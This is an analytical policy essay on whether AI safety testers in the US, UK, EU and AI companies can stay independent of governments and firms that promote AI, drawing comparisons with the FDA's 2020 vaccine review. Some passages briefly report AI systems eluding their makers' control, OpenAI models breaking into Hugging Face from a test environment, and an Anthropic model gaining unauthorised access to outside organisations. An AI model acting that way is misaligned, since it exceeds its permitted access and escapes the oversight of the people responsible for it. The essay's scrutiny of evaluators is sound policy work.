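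By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The approvals included the first gene therapy for inherited deafness and a new weight-loss pill. Early access to these drugs is a real benefit to patients, to be weighed against the critics' worries. It is too soon to know whether the short reviews missed anything, since black box warnings often come years after approval.

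Makary resigned in May 2026, after 13 months, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November Reuters reported, from six sources and internal documents, that the agency had shelved the programme. HHS denied this and said the FDA was refining the pilot after a public hearing in June. The evidence supports Reuters's account, since the council has gone dormant and career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. McGovern counts five approvals since Makary left, and the council did not vet the latest two. One of those two, a pancreatic cancer drug, still moved as fast as breakthrough cancer treatments typically do under the FDA's existing procedures. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had argued that many voucher drugs could have used such procedures, which would mean the programme added a risk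 of political influence for little extra benefit.

### Who can remove the regulator

Marks lost his own job in March 2025, after nine years as head of the biologics centre. HHS told him to resign or be fired, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in CIDRAP's *Ouster of top FDA vaccine official prompts concern from lawmakers, scientists*. The new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had long been sceptical of vaccines. Marks wrote in his resignation letter that he had been willing to address Kennedy's concerns about vaccine safety, but Kennedy wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". HHS replied that Marks had no place at the FDA if he would not support Kennedy's plans for better science and more transparency.

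Marks's threat in 2020 to resign over an unproven vaccine mattered because the White House needed the public to trust that vaccine. Kennedy did not need that trust, so Marks had no leverage over him. Protests followed from the biotechnology industry's main lobby group, scientists and the senior Republican senator Bill Cassidy, but they did not save Marks's job.

Marks's successors could see that a serious disagreement with the secretary was enough to end a career at the FDA. Marks did not lose his post for rejecting a particular product, so his case does not prove that a reviewer would be fired for an unwelcome verdict. But an evaluator who can be dismissed over such a disagreement needs unusual courage to refuse anything his superiors want.

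HHS also weakened the public checks that had helped the FDA in 2020. In spring 2025 it bypassed the vaccine advisory committee and had federal experts choose the strains for the next flu vaccine in private. In May Makary and Vinay Prasad, Marks's successor, announced a narrower policy on COVID-19 vaccines in a medical journal. Marks complained that they had allowed no open discussion and had taken over part of the CDC's job of recommending who should be vaccinated (Hayes, 2025, *Marks decries lack of transparency in FDA's revamped COVID vaccine policy*). He was right about the value of public meetings, though he had led the 2021 Pfizer review without holding one.

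The FDA has had no permanent commissioner since Makary left. The White House had hoped to install Heidi Overton while Republicans still controlled Congress, but it withdrew her nomination in November 2026 after she lost support in the Senate over her views on vaccines, abortion drugs and flavoured vapes. According to *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026), a Congress run by Democrats will now probably decide on the next commissioner, and may also investigate the vouchers.

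## The US government's AI testing centre and the White House

The independence of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is much less protected than the FDA's. No statute defines its work, it cannot refuse a product, and AI companies choose whether to let it test their models. In 2026 it lost two directors within three months, and White House officials restricted what it could publish. By October the White House, which was also campaigning for American leadership in AI, reportedly wanted the centre's senior staff to answer directly to it.

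### Three names and a small budget

The Biden administration created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to NIST. Its present name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

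The centre does some promotion as well as testing. In February 2026 NIST announced that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in international talks on AI evaluation. Hatheway (2026) pointed out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the centre describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not as an independent evaluator. People with those duties can still run honest tests, but a bad result for an American company makes the rest of their job harder.

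The centre gets access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, so outsiders can no longer check there what the companies promised.

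That detail comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the fullest account of the centre's troubles up to July. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a good deal of AI safety work, and Transformer favours a stronger centre. It puts the centre's funding this year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British equivalent has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News puts the funding gap at eight to one, apparently because it counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

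The centre has good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But it lacks the "deep bench" that made recusal workable at the FDA in 2020. In a unit this small, one departure or conflict of interest can remove much of the expertise on a subject.

### A director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but he was out four days later. According to Transformer, the White House removed him, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Earlier in the year the government had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's account that Burns was still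 onboarding when it chose Chris Fall instead. Both accounts could be true if the White House objected to Burns and Commerce then chose someone else.

Burns had worked for two of the companies whose models he would be testing. This was a reasonable concern, since Anthropic's competitors might have doubted his neutrality. Recusal from decisions about his former employers, or a waiting period, could have addressed it. But dismissing him because the administration disliked one of those employers makes the director's job depend on the White House's current view of a company the centre tests.

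Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks and expected to announce a successor "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News reported that there was still no permanent director. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, was also doing the director's job.

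Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August asking him to justify both departures. He treats Fall's exit as another White House dismissal, but Axios and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Fall resigned, and the evidence of pressure is much stronger in Burns's case. Neither man is known to have left because of a test result. Still, the next director will know that a predecessor lost the job within a week because of where he used to work.

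### Which assessments the public can read

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. It required the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. CAISI was not one of the three bodies, although it had been testing such models for years.

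A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre could still test models and share results within the government. Some officials complained to the newspaper that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

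Officials said they feared that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold some findings, because others could copy the method from a report that describes exactly how a model broke into a system. It is a weaker reason to withhold the conclusion, since an evaluator can publish how a model scored and whether its safeguards worked without describing the attack.

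Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

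The centre soon resumed publishing, at least on Chinese models. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which NIST released on 17 July, judged the Chinese company's model similar in overall abilities to an OpenAI model released six months earlier and similar in hacking abilities to an Anthropic model released four months earlier. The same month, the centre and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. A report on GLM-5.3 followed after that model's release in August. ABC News's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

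The public cannot read the centre's view of the leading American models. That was largely true before June as well, because the assessed models named in NIST's list of the centre's news since the June 2025 renaming are all Chinese. The halt therefore took away little that the public already had. It mattered more for what might have come next, as the centre had just signed agreements to test five American companies' models before release.

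Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. Z.ai publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can test them, whereas American companies show the centre unreleased products in confidence. But the security argument is harder to defend when the government publishes the hacking ability of a Chinese model and nothing comparable about an American one already on sale. If a regulator published reviews only of foreign vaccines, its citizens would know less about the vaccines they were most likely to use.

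### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

Within days of the reported halt, the government had to decide what to do about the most capable models on the market. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to a limited group of organisations to look for security flaws in software. In June it released a public version with extra safeguards. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the government then allowed only citizens to access Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

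The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, formally made the decision by imposing export controls. Transformer describes the real process as "a war of influence" among people close to the president. It cites a *Politico* report that named seven officials who weighed in, including Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fall was not among them. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. The following Monday, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for terms more favourable to the industry.

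Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence, and that the centre played an equally small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The account is cautiously worded and relies on other outlets' reporting and unnamed sources. An evaluation could also have influenced a decision without anyone telling a reporter.

These cases differ from the FDA's in 2020 because the officials above the evaluator first wanted more caution than the company did, and then less. Nobody had to wait for the centre's finding or explain a departure from it in either phase. Strictly speaking, nobody overrode the centre, because officials can only override a verdict that constrains them. The White House could decide in June 2026 without any evaluator's signature, whereas in December 2020 it could only press Stephen Hahn to sign the vaccine authorization faster.

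### A testing framework outsiders cannot read

Trump's June order also called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. A White House official said the government finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and then briefed AI companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. The White House would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish the text, and CBS News reported on 10 September that it still had not done so.

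It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass. But outsiders could know the framework's rules without seeing the questions, including which models it covers, who tests them, how long the tests take and what happens after a bad result. Semafor also noted that a company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to take part in a scheme it had not read.

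The FDA's experience shows the value of a public standard. When the White House resisted the FDA's requirement for two months of vaccine safety data, the companies already knew about the requirement, and the FDA could end the dispute by publishing it. If officials relaxed a threshold in the AI framework because a favoured company's model had failed it, only people in government and perhaps the companies would know.

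### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

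Trump wants the Force to coordinate the government's work so that the United States leads in a technology he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He also said it would protect American lives, but he did not specify its powers or who would oversee it (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). The White House says of the race for super intelligence, "We intend to win it," on its web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

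The Force is a looser acceleration programme than Operation Warp Speed, because Trump announced no target, deadline or budget for it. A vague goal may put more pressure on an evaluator. Warp Speed needed vaccines that worked, so a failed trial was useful to the people running it. The Force can treat almost any delay to an American model as falling behind China.

The Force's membership also overlaps with the bodies that set the tests. Bessent sits on the Force, and his department helps decide which models the classified process covers. Clayton leads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, although the NSA is part of the defence department. In 2020 Alex Azar oversaw both the vaccine programme and the FDA, but the FDA's own scientists still wrote the standard. In 2026 officials working to accelerate AI also help set the standard.

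### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, including a senior Commerce official's account that Lutnick had invited the same two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns arrived and left. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

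A White House official explained the plan to The Information by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions about AI. The handling of Mythos supports this, because the government's best technical experts had only a minor part in an argument about a technical question, and having too many officials in charge caused some of the confusion. Others argue that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the story ABC News carried.

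Critics worry that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". An informal reporting line adds to the worry because, without a document, it is hard to know what Kratsios or Cairncross may ask the centre to change, or whether its staff may refuse. When Azar took back a power from the FDA in 2020, he at least signed a memo that people could read and object to.

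The two readings predict different things.

| Evidence to look for | If the aim is control | If the aim is coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on American models | None, or only flattering ones | Reports with dangerous details removed |
| White House edits to drafts | Changes to conclusions | Cuts to classified material |
| A bad result before a release the White House favours | The release goes ahead without explanation | Officials delay it, or give reasons for proceeding |
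| The next director | Leaves after an unwelcome finding | Survives one |

The best evidence of the centre's independence would be how it handles a bad result, because independence makes no visible difference while everyone likes the findings. Funding would be weaker evidence than it looks, since a government can pay generously for tests it never publishes. The number of publications is also a poor guide. In October the centre, with the NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that act outside their instructions. On 24 November it opened a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February 2027. The draft covers how to measure uplift, meaning how much a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do. This work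 is useful, but none of it could embarrass a company. Under the October guidance, developers should notify the government of incidents and share information publicly, a standard that the centre's own work on American models does not meet.

So far the record supports the critics' concerns about White House control, but it does not show that findings were falsified. The need to coordinate between departments does not explain the June halt, because officials can share a report without publishing it. No one has produced a finding that the White House rewrote. The closest is Khanna's complaint that the centre no longer publishes results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's own AI plan had told it to study both and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Deference to industry is an unlikely motive for this change, because American companies would gain from the comparison. Khanna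 asked Lutnick for answers by 1 September, including the specific reasons for blocking the reports.

### What Congress could change

Two proposals in Congress would strengthen the centre. The House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June. The bill would write the centre's existing tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to authorize. Members who wanted closer to $100 million had to drop their amendments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money the centre could do similar work "maybe a little bit better".

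The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorize $100 million and take the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and supervise independent organisations that audit AI companies. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. By July the sponsors had not introduced the bill. Its provisions overriding state AI laws were too broad for most Democrats, so the sponsors tried to pass other parts separately. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a bill with those provisions even less likely to pass but could help the sections on the centre. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

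An older plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. The table compares the three proposals, using Transformer's description of the bills.

| Proposal | Appointment | Money | Publication | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | No protection described | Up to $20 million | No right described | Current tasks become law; a study considers more powers and a move |
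| Great American AI Act (draft) | No longer under NIST's director | $100 million | No right described | Licenses auditors, but cannot block a model |
| CAISI+ | Director becomes the president's principal adviser on AI risks, by law | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Annual reports to Congress | A study considers subpoenas and compulsory access to models |

A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or quietly give its work to someone else, as Trump's June order partly did. But it would not by itself have kept Burns in his post or prevented the June halt. To do that, the law would also have to limit the reasons for dismissing a director and require the centre to publish at least a summary of each finding by a fixed date. CAISI+ comes closest to this. It would put the director near the president, as the White House now says it wants,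 but would also give the director a legal right to deliver warnings. The GAO would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would examine its scientific rigour. An annual report to Congress would still come too late for anyone deciding whether to use a model released that week.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, because a department whose mission is economic growth may not welcome bad news about a growing industry. The alternatives have conflicts of interest too. The Energy Department has secure facilities, but it has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, and its laboratories are part of the Genesis Mission, the administration's flagship programme for using AI in science. The Defence Department buys AI and has already fallen out with Anthropic over how it may use the company's models. The State Department knows about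 international negotiation, but the administration wants to export American AI to allies. A move would replace one conflict of interest with another unless the law also protected the director and the findings.

Bullock expected little movement in Congress until "some scary thing happens". Reports that AI systems had eluded their makers' control became public that summer. Trump responded in September with the voluntary White House Accord, which calls for "tremendous self-policing" by the companies. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were policing themselves.

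## AI testing inside governments that promote AI: the United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom and the European Union also house the bodies that test or police advanced AI models inside governments that want more AI in their economies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power over AI companies, but it has expert staff, a large budget and the prime minister's attention. The EU's AI Office can demand information, test models and fine companies, but it gained those powers only in August 2026.

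### Britain's testers move closer to the prime minister

The British government set up the institute in 2023. Until 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which presented safety research partly as a means to growth. When DSIT announced a fund for AI security research in 2025, it predicted that the fund would raise public confidence and drive long-term economic growth, in line with the government's plan to accelerate AI adoption.

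Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the department that month. He moved responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and public-sector adoption of AI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). He also created an AI Taskforce to direct the government's overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth, prosperity and public services. The institute's testers still share a department with people promoting AI, but now work closer to the prime minister.

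Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October that the institute does independent testing because the government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess their own products (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026). He also promised to keep Britain "at the forefront of AI innovation". The institute is independent of the companies in that sense, but not of ministers.

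### Money, staff and a shared adviser

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, has far less of both. In October 2026 the British government promised the UK institute another £120 million, nearly two years of its current funding. The money was part of a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents as a way to both guard against AI's risks and build up British AI companies. A fund that invests directly in such companies received another £60 million.

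The package also included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and Google DeepMind will be a partner. The credits will go to the laboratory, not the institute, but the institute tests both companies' models and is part of the same government. A minister who acted on a damaging finding about either company could put that company's support for the laboratory at risk.

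The AI Security Institute has its own ties to the industry. It has expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind under a new research agreement, according to its website. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute advertises this kind of experience as a strength, although it contributed to Collin Burns losing his job in Washington. The experience is useful because few people who have never built such models know how to test them, but it also means that some evaluators will be judging former colleagues' work.

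Jade Leung, who had previously led OpenAI's governance team, helped both to run the institute's tests and to promote the AI industry. Until the end of September 2026, she was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that when she stepped back, Narayan thanked her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres.

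Like Leung, Peter Marks held two such roles, at the FDA and Operation Warp Speed, in May 2020. Leung's dual role mattered less because the institute does not authorise products, so she never had to approve a model she had helped to promote. She could still influence which findings reached the prime minister and how worrying they sounded. The arrangement also gave the prime minister an adviser who understood the tests.

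Leung is now the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, so some of the overlap remains. The government said she gave up the full-time posts because of personal circumstances, not a conflict of interest. Her successor as the prime minister's adviser could presumably hold a post at the institute too.

### What the institute finds, and whether it changes a release

When AI companies release a major model, they usually publish a report on how they and others tested it. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. This is good evidence that the institute's testers are skilled, because a company gains little by crediting outsiders with finding flaws that do not exist.

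It is weaker evidence that the institute influences releases. A company may fix a flaw before launch, fix it later or leave it unfixed. The US government did interfere with the releases of all three models, but Transformer does not link those decisions to the British findings. The institute may well have made these models safer by giving the companies a list of flaws to fix, but there is no public case of a company cancelling or postponing a launch at its request.

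The institute also publishes research under its own name. It found that two leading Chinese models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This should worry any government that relies on American companies to keep dangerous abilities behind safeguards, because those safeguards now delay the spread of such abilities for less time. The finding was also fairly easy for a British body to publish, since it did not embarrass a British company or minister.

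### When the White House asked companies to keep models from Britain

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. It made the model available only to a group of American organisations.

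On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test these models either. *Politico* had reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

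A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a sensible reason to delay access to a model that is unusually good at hacking, such as Mythos 5.1. It is less convincing for models that the companies were launching anyway, because customers could use those models while the testers were still waiting for access.

*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a *Telegraph* report that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and the US government to keep its access to models before release. The talks had taken place at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. Narayan said institute scientists were now testing the latest models,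 but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas *Politico*'s report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

This episode supports keeping the institute close to ministers, because an isolated research body could hardly have raised its problem with the White House. It also shows that voluntary access is fragile, since the companies broke no promise a British court could enforce, and another request from Washington could shut the institute out again. An evaluator in that position has reason to be careful about what it publishes on American models.

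In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. The institute, by contrast, has more than a hundred experts but no law to enforce. Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*), but the institute cannot make them comply.

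### A warning the prime minister wanted to hear

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter. His office published it the next day, and he quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

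Few government scientists get a warning to a head of government, and then to the public, within a day, but this one was useful to Burnham. Britain will lead the G-20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on keeping AI under control. The passages he quoted were about AI in general. Scientists would need more independence to tell him that a particular company's new model was unsafe in the week that the company announced a large investment in Britain.

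### Europe's enforcers and promoters share an office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. When the Commission organised the office in 2024, it created two units to enforce the rules, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. Three other units were mainly meant to promote AI, and covered research excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, and using AI for the good of society. All five answered to the same director. The commissioner now in charge, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for "technological sovereignty", which includes helping Europe build more of its own technology.

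Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Commission could not enforce those rules until a year later. The table shows the Commission's main powers, drawn from the Act and from *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission may do |
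|---|---|
| 91 | Demand technical documents and other information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require the company to give access to it |
| 93 | Require a company to comply or reduce a serious risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The 3 per cent limit applies once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to hand over information or give access, so a developer that declines to take part risks a fine, unlike in Britain.

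The Act does not, however, require a company to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the model stays on the market unless the Commission acts. In 2020, by contrast, the White House needed the FDA to authorise a vaccine before it could be distributed. Anyone who wanted to protect a favoured AI company would only need the Commission to delay, and outsiders can rarely tell whether pressure or a heavy workload caused a delay.

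Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff to handle its workload when the powers took effect.

### Enforcement so far

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

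The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

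In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews reported that the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The British institute could only have accepted those documents or asked again.

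Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties mostly concern models on the EU market, while OpenAI's agents were still being tested. The steps reported so far, requests for information, are also the mildest available. They show that the office is willing to question powerful companies, but not yet that the Commission would restrict a popular model while its own officials are trying to speed up the use of AI.

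### The scientific panel

Under the AI Act, the Commission can receive warnings from a scientific panel of experts who are outside its staff and must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model. It can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation, which would help a unit of 36 people.

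Panel members risk less than the office's own staff by reporting an unwelcome finding, because they have careers elsewhere. But the Commission appoints them, and Article 90 does not require it to act on their alerts. The FDA did not have to follow its vaccine advisers either, but they voted in public, so people could see if it ignored their advice. An alert that only officials see puts much less pressure on them to act.

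The panel also needs to know what is happening inside the companies. If the Commission learned about the Hugging Face attack from a blog post, outside scientists would probably not have heard sooner. The Act lets the panel ask the Commission to request information, but the panel has to suspect a problem before it knows what to request. The office's confidential channel for whistleblowers, which opened in August, may produce better early warnings than the panel, or give the panel something to investigate.

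### Should testers and promoters share a home?

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a home with | AI strategy and public-sector adoption | Units that promote research and innovation |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Can require it |
| Power over a release | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| Expert staff | More than 100 | 36 in the evaluation unit |
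| Main source of influence | Skill and closeness to the prime minister | Law |
| How promotion could prevail | Ministers ignore or soften a finding | Commission delays enforcement |

The first argument for keeping AI promotion and testing together is that governments listen to people who help them achieve their goals. Ministers who believe that safety makes the public more willing to use AI will also pay for testing. CAISI had capable testers too, but it played little part when the White House decided what to do about Mythos.

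Governments also use AI. In two British pilot programmes, officials used it to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. A government that depends on AI for such work will suffer when the AI fails, so it has a selfish reason to want honest tests. Evaluators who work alongside these users can learn which failures matter in practice. Few people can test advanced models well, so splitting these people between two bodies could leave both short of expertise.

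Promoting AI brings benefits that a minister can announce this year, such as a data centre or an investment, while the harm from a dangerous model is uncertain and may come after the minister has left office. If one department both promotes and tests AI, its head can settle this conflict in private, whereas the government has to reject a separate evaluator's advice more openly. Public trust is another reason to separate the two roles, because people have less reason to believe a reassuring test result from an organisation that wants them to use the product.

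Combining AI testing with AI promotion is easier to defend in Britain than in the EU. The institute cannot compel anyone, so most of its influence comes from being close to ministers. Moving it to a distant agency without giving it legal powers would probably make it more independent but less useful. The AI Office needs that closeness less because companies have to answer it. The Commission could give its enforcement units a separate director and a separate commissioner without losing any legal powers. Moving enforcement out of the Commission would be harder because EU lawmakers would have to amend the AI Act, which gives those powers to the Commission itself.

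## Safety evaluators employed by AI companies

The company that built an AI model usually tests it most thoroughly. Its testers see the model first and know it best, but they answer to executives who want to sell it. In 2020 Moncef Slaoui led Operation Warp Speed, Stephen Hahn ran the FDA and Alex Azar oversaw both, whereas the chief executive of an AI company does the equivalent of all three jobs.

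### How a test result reaches the person who decides

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for turning test results into decisions about a model. The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company staff, with some outside help | Company experts, who also draft a risk report | Company staff, with outside experts as needed |
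| Who reviews | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders | Other staff and usually some outsiders | In-house governance bodies |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An in-house governance body |
| Board's part | Can review and reverse a decision | Hears afterwards, but must approve in one case | None set out |
| Room to relax the rules | If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide recommendations do not bind the company | Adoption may depend on what rivals do |

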